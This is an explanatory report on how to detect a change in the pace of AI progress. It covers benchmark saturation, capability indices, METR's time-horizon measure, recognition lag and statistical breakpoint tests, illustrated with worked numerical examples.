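# Detecting changes in the pace of AI progress: early indicators and expert surveys

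## What is a shift in the pace of AI progress, and why look for it early?

Artificial intelligence systems improve from year to year, but the rate of improvement varies. Researchers track this mainly with standard tests. A *shift* is a lasting change in the rate, and its *breakpoint* is the estimated date at which the trend line changes slope. Analysts usually draw the line through *frontier models*, which were among the most capable models at the time of their release. Two speed-ups stand out in recent data, one in 2024 and one that began late in 2025. Experts have tended to adjust their forecasts only after such changes happened.

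### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets anyone compare models. MMLU, one of the best known, is an exam in 57 subjects. When it appeared in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43%, against roughly 90% for human experts, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. After that, many frontier models scored in the high 80s, a few points apart. Models kept improving, but their MMLU scores had little room left to rise.

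This loss of resolution is called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are also near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are close together but not near that limit, the paper calls this stagnation, because a new kind of model may still score clearly higher. The paper's index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. Suppose the first model scores 90%, the fifth scores 80%, and the standard error is 5 points. Then R is 2 and the index is about 0.02, so the benchmark still separates the models well. If the gap were only 2 points with the same standard error, R would be 0.4 and the index about 0.85.

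Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language benchmarks, and 29 scored 0.7 or more, their threshold for high saturation. That count depends on how the score handles the number of questions in a test. The default setting treats a test of 10,000 questions as though it had 100, to stop the largest tests from dominating. When they used the full question counts, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed.

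Benchmarks used to take longer to saturate. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) lists an image-recognition challenge from 2010 on which AI passed human performance in 2015, and a speech-recognition test from 2000 on which it did not do so until 2017. Leading benchmarks now often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues.

Benchmarks are hard to use for studying long trends because each one works only within a band of difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though the second model was much better. Between a benchmark's floor and ceiling, scores tend to follow an S-curve, which distorts the apparent pace of progress. If capability rose by the same amount every year, the yearly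 scores on a standard S-curve might be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, with gains of 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 percentage points. Someone who watched only this benchmark would wrongly report a speed-up followed by a slowdown.

Moving to a harder test breaks the series. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for MMLU or MATH-500, an older mathematics test, in the developers' reports for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Developers may drop a test because it is saturated, but cost and marketing could also be reasons. A researcher who wants ten years of data ends up with short series that barely overlap.

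### A jump, a change of slope and a burst

Suppose someone has combined those short series into a *capability index*, which gives each model one number estimated from many benchmarks. We still need to define "faster". The invented figures below show a steady pace and three departures from it, all beginning after quarter 3.

| Quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
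| Steady pace | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 | 116 |
| One-off jump | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 114 | 116 | 118 | 120 | 122 |
| Lasting change of slope | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 110 | 114 | 118 | 122 | 126 |
| Burst that fades | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 110 | 114 | 118 | 120 | 122 |

The jump adds six extra points at once, and then the old pace of two points a quarter resumes. In the change of slope, the pace doubles to four points a quarter and stays there, so this is the only one of the three that counts as a shift. In the burst, the pace doubles for three quarters and then drops back.

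All three series stand at 118 in quarter 6. An analyst can recognize the jump from its earlier path, at least in clean data. But the burst and the change of slope have had identical values up to that point, so no statistical test can separate them. The analyst must either wait for more data or bring in an argument about causes. The difference matters to a forecaster because by quarter 12 the changed slope would lead to 142 and the burst to 130.

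An example of this problem arose in February 2026. The organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. METR had found that the horizon at 50% success had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fitted an S-curve to METR's 15 frontier models and estimated that growth had stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025. The paper treats base models and reasoning as two technologies whose effects multiply each other. In its account, gains in base models were levelling off when OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, introduced training for step-by-step reasoning, which then drove progress for a while along its own S-curve.

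Their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted it to raw task lengths, where the few longest horizons dominate the error, whereas METR had fitted logarithms. They say the two fits are not directly comparable, and they offered the plateau as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth. The newest model in their data dated from November 2025, and later evidence points the other way. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well models judge which research experiments are worth running, dates a shift towards faster improvement to December 2025. It doesn't measure the time horizon, so this result doesn't directly refute the S-curve, but it is hard to reconcile with a general levelling-off.

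One part of Ge and colleagues' argument still holds. They prove that several S-curves, staggered in time and multiplied together, can look like sustained exponential growth until the last one flattens. A long trend may therefore consist of bursts that happen to follow one another closely. This is why a claim that the pace has shifted lastingly is incomplete until its author says for how long.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

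Economists classify statistics by when they change relative to the business cycle, and the same classification is useful for AI progress. A *coincident indicator* changes at the same time as the quantity of interest. If that quantity is the capability of public models, one example is a new frontier model's score on an unsaturated benchmark. A *lagging indicator*, such as national productivity statistics, changes afterwards. Sarma and colleagues found no visible aggregate effect of AI in these statistics in early 2026, long after models had become far more capable.

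A *leading indicator* tends to change before the quantity of interest does. The most closely watched candidate is the share of AI research and development that AI systems carry out themselves, since a laboratory that automates more of its research should produce better models sooner. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI carried out 1% of its research and development autonomously in March 2026, with only broad human supervision, and that the share had reached 26% by August. These figures appear in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include academics and AI company staff.

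The idea that this indicator changes before the pace of progress does is a hypothesis. Sarma and colleagues rank the indicator as the most relevant one for rapid capability gains, but they also observe that more automation may be needed just to maintain the old pace as research gets harder. In that case, the share could rise steeply without a shift in pace.

### Recognition lag

*Recognition lag* is the time between a shift and the date on which a method, survey or forecaster registers it. It builds up in stages.

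The first delay occurs because developers use new systems internally before releasing them, as Chan and colleagues stress, so substantial change can occur out of public view. Testing the released model adds another delay. Akhtar and colleagues found that many public leaderboards are not updated regularly and may omit new models.

Analysis takes longer still, because a change in a trend shows up only after several data points follow it. *TasteVal* considers a break date only if at least three frontier models lie on each side. If such models came out every two months, an analyst using this rule could not report a break until four months after the first model that followed it.

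Publication then adds to the delay. *TasteVal* dates its break to December 2025 and came out ten months later, in October 2026. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues published a breakpoint that they placed in April 2024, about twenty months earlier. Both gaps overstate the unavoidable delay, because the researchers first had to build their measurement tools, and repeating the measurement would take less time. Still, slow publication is common in this field, where models change quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that almost all the results in one group it reviews describe a model that has since been replaced.

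Last, forecasters have to read the evidence and revise their forecasts, and the revisions appear in an expert survey only at its next round. The stages can overlap, and some people skip most of them. For example, an engineer at a frontier laboratory may notice a change months before it appears in benchmark data. Recognition lag therefore depends on the observer, and comparing two methods means comparing the evidence available to each on the same date.

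### What lateness costs, and what a false alarm costs

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI can complete software tasks that take a person about 30 minutes with 80% success, and that this task length doubles every seven months. A planner who extends that trend for two years would expect AI to handle tasks of a little over five hours. If the doubling time instead drops to four months at the start of the period, the task length reaches 32 hours, or four working days. The planner's estimate would be too low by a factor of two after ten months and by a factor of six after twenty-four. A project timed to be ready for five-hour tasks in two years would be about ten months late.

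Some safety rules would depend on detecting such a change. AI companies publish thresholds of dangerous capability that trigger extra safeguards when a model crosses them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a threshold for automated AI research based on the rate of progress. The method is to quantify progress, establish a baseline trend, and determine whether a new model breaks it. Under such a rule, recognizing the change late would delay the safeguards by the same amount of time.

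Legislation already moves more slowly than model development. Chan and colleagues argue that if AI research began to accelerate itself, progress would move too fast for normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence came in. Even ordinary economic adjustment measures need to start early. Sarma and colleagues note that building retraining capacity and improving unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, and they consider annual assessments too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

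*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* takes a calmer view, arguing that institutions can plan for the trend because it is steady rather than sudden. That answers the worry about jumps, but it is less reassuring about a change in the rate of progress. Such a change involves no sudden event, and it can leave a plan years out of date while each new model looks like a modest advance on the last.

False alarms do harm that is harder to see and easy to underweight, because it is diffuse and delayed. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance costs that start-ups, unlike large incumbents, cannot afford, barriers to open-source development, and research that nobody pursues. False alarms are also not rare. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated histories in which the pace never changed, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average.

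Let L be the harm from missing a real shift and F the harm from acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile when the probability that the shift is real exceeds F/(F + L). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If missing a real shift would do nine times as much harm, the threshold falls to 10%, and even a fairly unreliable warning can justify action. The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows L or F. Sarma and colleagues warn that an appeal to catastrophic risk can make almost any precaution seem justified. They favour steps that are useful at either pace, such as building the capacity to evaluate models. Those steps don't depend on a warning, so early warning matters mainly for more burdensome measures, where a mistake does the most harm.

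### An acknowledged weakness

The first evidence gap Bengio and colleagues list is that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will acquire particular capabilities, or when further investment will bring diminishing returns. Researchers also poorly understand how benchmark results relate to performance in real work, so even a perfect forecast of scores would leave the consequences uncertain. Bengio and colleagues also find minimal empirical understanding of what happens when AI speeds up its own development, which is the mechanism most likely to make past trends misleading. In their account, policymakers risk either underestimating capabilities that emerge quickly or overreacting to advances that may have no practical effect.

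To test fairly whether a method can detect a shift before expert forecasts do, researchers need *real-time data*, the scores as they stood on each past date, without later additions and corrections. Finding the 2024 speed-up in today's data is weak evidence that a method gives early warning, because today's data include everything that came after. The test compares the date when the method would have raised an alarm with the date when forecasters changed their estimates. It also counts false alarms, those raised when the pace had not changed. With only two recent speed-ups to test against, a method could pass by luck.

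## How can AI progress be measured on one scale?

Researchers have found two ways to build a series of measurements long enough to show a change of pace. A capability index links benchmarks statistically, using the results of models tested on more than one. METR's time horizon rates each task by how long it takes humans, a scale that is independent of AI.

### Joining benchmarks through shared models

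Ho and colleagues, from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, assume that one number can describe a model's capability and another a benchmark's difficulty. Their formula predicts the score of a given model on a given benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty, and σ is the standard S-curve, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, a model with a capability of 2 should score 50%. A model with a capability of 1.5 should score σ(−1), or 27%, and one with a capability of 2.5 should score 73%. At a capability of 4, the expected score is 98% and the benchmark is saturated.

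The formula comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. The theory normally works with answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to average scores on whole benchmarks because question-level results don't exist for many of the tests they wanted to include.

An invented example shows how different tests can be joined on one scale. On an easy test with difficulty 0 and slope 1, model P scores 50% and model Q scores 88%, so their capabilities are 0 and 2. On a harder test, Q scores 12% and a newer model, R, scores 50%. If this test also has a slope of 1, its difficulty and R's capability must both be 4. R is therefore 4 units ahead of P, although the two never took the same test.

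But the slope of the hard test was a guess. If it is 2, the same scores put R at 3. Another model that took both tests can show which slope is right. Suppose model S scores 27% on the hard test. With a slope of 1, S has a capability of 3 and should score 95% on the easy test; with a slope of 2, it has a capability of 2.5 and should score 92%. Whether R leads P by 4 units or by 3 therefore depends on a difference of three percentage points on a nearly saturated test. Real data have many more links between tests, but the weakness is general because the models that connect an old test to a new one often score near the ceiling of the old test and the floor of the new one.

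Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores a complete table would hold. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the tests. Then they used least squares, which adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. A mild penalty on large values keeps estimates based on little data from becoming extreme.

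The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, because every difference C − D stays the same. Neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore used WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test from 2019, as an anchor, with its difficulty set to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. Other choices of anchor changed the estimates only slightly.

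Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the ECI keeps the formula but replaces least squares with a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. The scale now fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic has its own version, built mostly on internal benchmarks. According to a profile page titled *Epoch AI*, that version's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

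Each update to the index re-estimates all the models' scores together. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's score can therefore change even when nobody has tested that model again. Scores as they stood on an earlier date have to come from archived copies of the index.

### Weights that nobody chose

The simplest alternative is to average each model's scores, counting every benchmark equally. This is transparent, but the averages aren't comparable when models take different tests. A weak model tested only on easy benchmarks can average 75%, while a stronger one that also took the hard ones averages 50%. A saturated benchmark also keeps its full weight in the average.

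The index avoids both problems, but its fitting procedure also gives some scores more weight than others. A score is more informative about capability where a small gain in capability would change it a lot. In the formula, that sensitivity is α × s × (1 − s), where s is the expected score. In a least-squares fit, a score's influence on the model's estimated capability grows with the square of the sensitivity, so a score of 95% has about a twenty-eighth of the influence that a score of 50% would have on the same benchmark. As top models saturate a benchmark, it therefore loses influence on the comparison between them, without anyone having to remove it.

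Steep benchmarks gain influence in the same way. Epoch AI compares two tests of equal difficulty: ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. If the two tests were equally noisy, a mid-range ARC-AGI score would count about seven times as much in a least-squares fit. (The Bayesian version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and relies less on the noisy ones.)

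A benchmark also has more influence on the capability estimates when it has scores for more models. One with a hundred scores adds a hundred terms to the sum that the computer minimizes. If a benchmark has only two scores, the computer can match both almost exactly by adjusting that benchmark's difficulty and slope, so those scores barely affect any model's capability estimate.

Ho and colleagues point out that if someone arbitrarily splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and enters them as separate tests, the same questions get twice the weight. An equal-weight average has this flaw too. The same problem can arise without deliberate splitting. If developers and academics publish ten coding benchmarks and one vision benchmark in a year, the index will lean towards coding, and a model that improved mainly at coding will seem to have improved more in general than it did.

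Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks affects the estimated pace by dropping benchmarks at random and refitting, a hundred times. The median estimate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This is reassuring about the long-run average, but random deletion tends to preserve the mix of subjects, so it wouldn't reveal the effect of a year in which most new tests favoured one skill. They also compared benchmarks whose results frontier laboratories advertise with other benchmarks. Models' estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the advertised ones, equal to between two and three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

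Principal component analysis derives its weights from patterns in the scores. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The standard method needs a score for every model on every benchmark, so an analyst has to fill the gaps or discard models. A cluster of similar tests still gets extra weight because their scores move together.

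Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of this kind that Greg Burnham ran on nearly the same data for Epoch AI. Two components explained most of the variance. The first closely resembled the capability index. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness," combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. The index's errors show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted, while Google's Gemini models scored higher.

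A single number is a good summary of general ability, but it depends on the mix of tests. If Epoch AI had weighted vision and coding differently, Claude and Gemini models would have changed places in some comparisons. This matters most for measuring the pace of progress when a developer with different strengths takes the lead, because part of the apparent gain may then be a difference in specialization.

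### METR's yardstick: human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon using 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest tasks are single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The longest are research-engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*).

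METR first establishes how long each task takes people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For the rest it relies on expert estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs each AI model six times per task and fits a curve to the results:

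probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is the index formula again, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. Ho and colleagues infer difficulty from the scores of AI models, whereas METR measures it by timing people on the tasks.

Suppose a model's 50% horizon is two hours and β is 1, using natural logarithms. Its chance of completing an eight-hour task is 20%, and its chance of completing a 30-minute task is 80%. The 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is more useful where a failure has serious consequences or is hard to notice.

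Both figures describe how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster. A model may also succeed every time on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who already knew the code would often be faster.

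Readers often ask for a 99% horizon. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR estimated that measuring one would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with almost no broken tasks. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

The capability index and METR's time horizon agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that METR had measured, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, meaning that the index accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizon. Across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. The fitted line gives a horizon of exp(3.69C − 4.58) minutes, where C is the capability score. For GPT-5, with C = 2.65, that is about three hours, not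 far from METR's own figure. Capability rises by an average of 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6, or doubles it about every four months.

Some of this agreement would exist anyway, because newer models do better on almost everything. Both measures also contain a lot of coding and reasoning, where developers have invested most. If both show a speed-up in the same month, that is weaker evidence than if the measures were independent.

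### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. In its February 2026 progress report, METR described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR that month estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that interval covers about fifteen months of progress. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and Metavert's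 *METR Benchmarking* notes that just 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Because there are so few failures to analyze, the analyst's choices have more influence on the estimates. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. A 20% cut equals little more than a month of progress at the recent rate, so the trend changed little. The correction matters more for detecting a recent shift, because that depends on the recent models.

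METR published its latest revision on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The revision adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but the results now depend more on estimates of human time, since few people can be hired to spend weeks on a test problem.

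Critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR concedes much of the first point. Its tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, and it found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. A test that overstates real ability by a constant factor can still be used to detect a change of pace, because the growth rate is unaffected. A widening gap between test results and real ability is more serious because it inflates the growth rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is widening, since the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence, but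 unlike most complaints about realism, it directly concerns the growth rate.

### Does capability have a unit?

Epoch AI says that the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Epoch AI calls absolute slopes meaningless but treats a change in slope as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The figures below apply that rate to an invented series.

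| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, in points | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Time horizon, in hours | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 32 |

Progress is perfectly steady when measured in points, but when it is measured in hours, each year's gain is four times the last. Both scales rank the same models in the same order, and nothing in the data makes points a truer measure of capability than hours. Temperature units are based on a physical theory, but no theory defines a unit of general AI capability. An apparent acceleration may therefore result from the choice of scale.

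The index relies on an S-curve to make its steps equal. On every benchmark, the curve treats a rise from 27% to 50% as the same gain as a rise from 50% to 73%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, and it fitted just as well, with an R² of 0.868 against the S-curve's 0.864. So the data don't show that the S-curve is the right shape, though the two shapes are similar enough in the middle range that they wouldn't yield very different trends. Both assume that every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores would establish the order of the models but not the distances between them.

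Equal multiples of human time are not equally hard for AI, even though human time looks like a more natural unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. In Lee's figures, GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1's was 40 minutes in December 2024. Frontier models crossed most of the range where difficulty hardly rises between those dates, so METR's chart probably exaggerates their progress in that period.

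A sudden doubling of the pace of progress is still a doubling when capability is measured on a different scale, such as hours instead of points. Suppose capability C rises at a rate v just before some date and at 2v just after it. On any other smooth, increasing scale g(C), the two rates are g′(C) × v and g′(C) × 2v, so their ratio is still two. A gradual acceleration on one scale, however, may not be an acceleration on another, as the table shows.

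This defence has two limits. First, it works only if the scale itself doesn't bend at the break. If capability rose steadily, the logarithm of the time horizon would seem to speed up at 2 minutes, where Fithian's easy stretch begins, and slow down at 30 minutes, where it ends. A join between two sets of benchmarks can produce a similar bend. Second, the ratio is exact only at the break, but analysts have to estimate slopes over many months to average out the noise, and the scale's curvature adds up over that time.

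Comparing forecasts with outcomes is safer, provided that everyone uses the same scale. If a forecaster expected the index to reach 150 in December and it got there in March of the same year, the forecast was nine months too late, however the scale is relabelled. Errors in points are less robust, because the choice of units can change which forecast was closer. Suppose the index reaches 150, equivalent to a horizon of 16 hours, after one forecaster predicted 140 and another predicted 158. In points, the second was closer, with an error of 8 against 10. But at five points per doubling, the forecasts correspond to 4 hours and about 48 hours, so in hours the first was closer, with an error of 12 against about 32.

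The reply also covers only forecasts that people actually made. Surprise is often measured against the old trend extended in a straight line, but a line that is straight on a scale of points is curved on a scale of hours. Whether a new model is "ahead of trend" can therefore depend on the scale, even when its release date and scores are undisputed. An analyst can fix the scale and the version of the index in advance, so that neither is chosen after seeing the result.

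## How is a real change of pace told apart from noise?

Suppose a capability index has been rising by 8 points a year and the pace suddenly increases to 15. The index will be 1.75 points above the old trend after three months, 3.5 points above it after six months, and 7 points above it after twelve.

One model's score is too uncertain to show that gap in its first few months. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 5 an ECI score of 161.6, with a 90% interval from 158.9 to 164.7. Other leading models also have margins of about 3 points either way. If the gap grows by 7 points a year, it takes about five months to exceed that margin.

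Models also scatter around the trend for reasons other than measurement error. Epoch AI allows for both this scatter and measurement error when it predicts the next record-setting model. On 9 June 2026, the date of the latest record in the data, the 90% prediction interval ran from 3 points below the trend to 5 above, and it widens for later dates. The trend was then rising by about 14 points a year. If the pace had doubled that day, a model exactly on the new trend would not have risen above the interval until mid-November.

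Results from several models give stronger evidence of a change than a result from one. A 90% margin of 3 points corresponds to a standard error of about 1.8. If a record-setting model appears every two months in the opening example, the estimated change of slope is 1.4 times its standard error after four months, 2.4 times after six and 3.5 times after eight. Statisticians usually want a ratio of about 2, so this index could give reasonable evidence after roughly six months at the earliest. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the analyst knows the old trend and the date of the change exactly, and that measurement error is the only noise. By the same calculation, doubling the noise or halving the change of slope makes the wait about 1.6 times as long.

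### Fitting a line with a bend

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the date too. The usual model is a line with one bend:

index = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here t is time and τ is the breakpoint. The last term is zero before τ, so the slope is b until then and b + c afterward. The two segments meet at τ, so the slope changes without a jump in the trend line.

From 149 models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI kept only the 17 that had set a record on release. It then tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint τ, fitted a, b and c by least squares for each one, and chose the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. To estimate the uncertainty, it resampled the data with replacement and repeated the fit on each sample. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. An analyst can therefore be fairly sure that the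 pace rose without knowing the date to within a year.

The search left out the first and last tenth of the period, because a few points at the edge can produce an extreme slope. This is sensible in a retrospective study, but it is awkward for early warning because it excludes almost five months at the end of the four-year period, where a forecaster most wants to find a break.

### Rules based on the ratio of slopes

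A computer will find a best-fitting bend in any data, even data from a steady process, so the analyst needs a rule for deciding whether the bend reflects a real change of pace. Ho and colleagues divide the slope after the bend by the slope before it and report an acceleration if the ratio exceeds a threshold. For historical data they set the threshold at 2, and the ratio for the 2024 speed-up was just below it, at 1.95.

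The rule is easy to explain, but it doesn't account for uncertainty in the ratio. A ratio of 2.1 counts as a detection whether it comes from three months of noisy data or three years of clean data. Even with better data, a threshold of 2 will miss an exact doubling of the pace about half the time, because accurate estimates will fall on both sides of 2.

Anterola and colleagues propose a much higher bar for their safety threshold, requiring progress at least five times faster than the baseline for at least three months. They calculate the rate by taking two models from the same company and dividing the difference in their scores by the time between their releases. The baseline has to come from a fixed period. If that period moved forward with the data, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and the ratio might never reach five, however fast progress became.

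They tried the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos scored 161, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times their baseline of 16.4. Compared with Claude Opus 4.6, released 61 days before Mythos, the ratio is 3.29. Neither ratio is close to five, but the difference between them shows how much the result depends on the choice of predecessor. If these scores are as uncertain as the public ones, the 90% margin on the ratio is about 0.7 over 134 days and about 1.6 over 61 days, even if the baseline is exact. The three-month minimum is therefore useful because it excludes short gaps, where the margin is larger.

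Anterola and colleagues also point out that a company could delay a release to avoid crossing the threshold. If Anthropic had released Mythos three months later with the same score, the ratio would have been 1.6. They would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, but outsiders often don't know that date.

### Why searching for a break makes ordinary tests too lenient

A significance test is the conventional way to take uncertainty into account. The Chow test compares one straight line through all the data with separate lines before and after a given date. *Topological Signatures of Imperial Stress* (2026), a study of trade in the ancient Mediterranean, gives its formula, which in slightly shorter notation is:

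F = [(R₁ − R₂)/k] / [R₂/(n − 2k)]

R₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and R₂ is the combined sum around the two lines. n is the number of data points, and k is the number of parameters per line, which is 2 (slope and intercept). A large F means that splitting the data reduces the errors by more than two extra parameters normally would.

The standard table of F values is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. *Topological Signatures of Imperial Stress* meets this condition by taking its main test dates, 260 and 310 CE, from the historical record. Researchers studying AI progress can rarely do this. Trying twelve dates and keeping the largest F makes a false positive much more likely. If the twelve tests were independent, at least one would pass at the 5% level 46% of the time even when the pace had not changed. Tests at neighbouring dates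 share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still far above 5%. An analyst who sees a bend in a chart and tests only that date has the same problem, because the data determined which date to test.

*TasteVal* fitted data on 17 frontier models and calculated F at every release date with enough models on each side. It then scrambled the errors around the single straight line to create 3,000 artificial histories without a break, and ran the same search on each. The p-value is the share of these histories in which the largest F was at least as high as the largest F in the real data.

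The researchers did this for two measures. The first is based on how much computing a model needs to match a reference result. Its largest F was 26.5, and fewer than one in a thousand artificial histories matched that, which is the basis for the December 2025 break. The second is based on how good the model's final results are. Its F peaked on the same date, but at only 7.2. The artificial histories gave that peak a p-value of 0.12, so the researchers kept the single straight line. An ordinary F table would have given a p-value of about 0.008, which looks like strong evidence of a break.

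Even for the clear break, the date was uncertain. When *TasteVal* resampled the data, the break fell on 11 December 2025 in 48% of the samples and mostly on nearby releases in the rest. The Chow test also allows the two fitted lines to be disconnected, so a one-off jump can produce a large F without a change of pace. To check for this, *TasteVal* fitted a continuous line with a bend, and the estimated pace after the break hardly changed.

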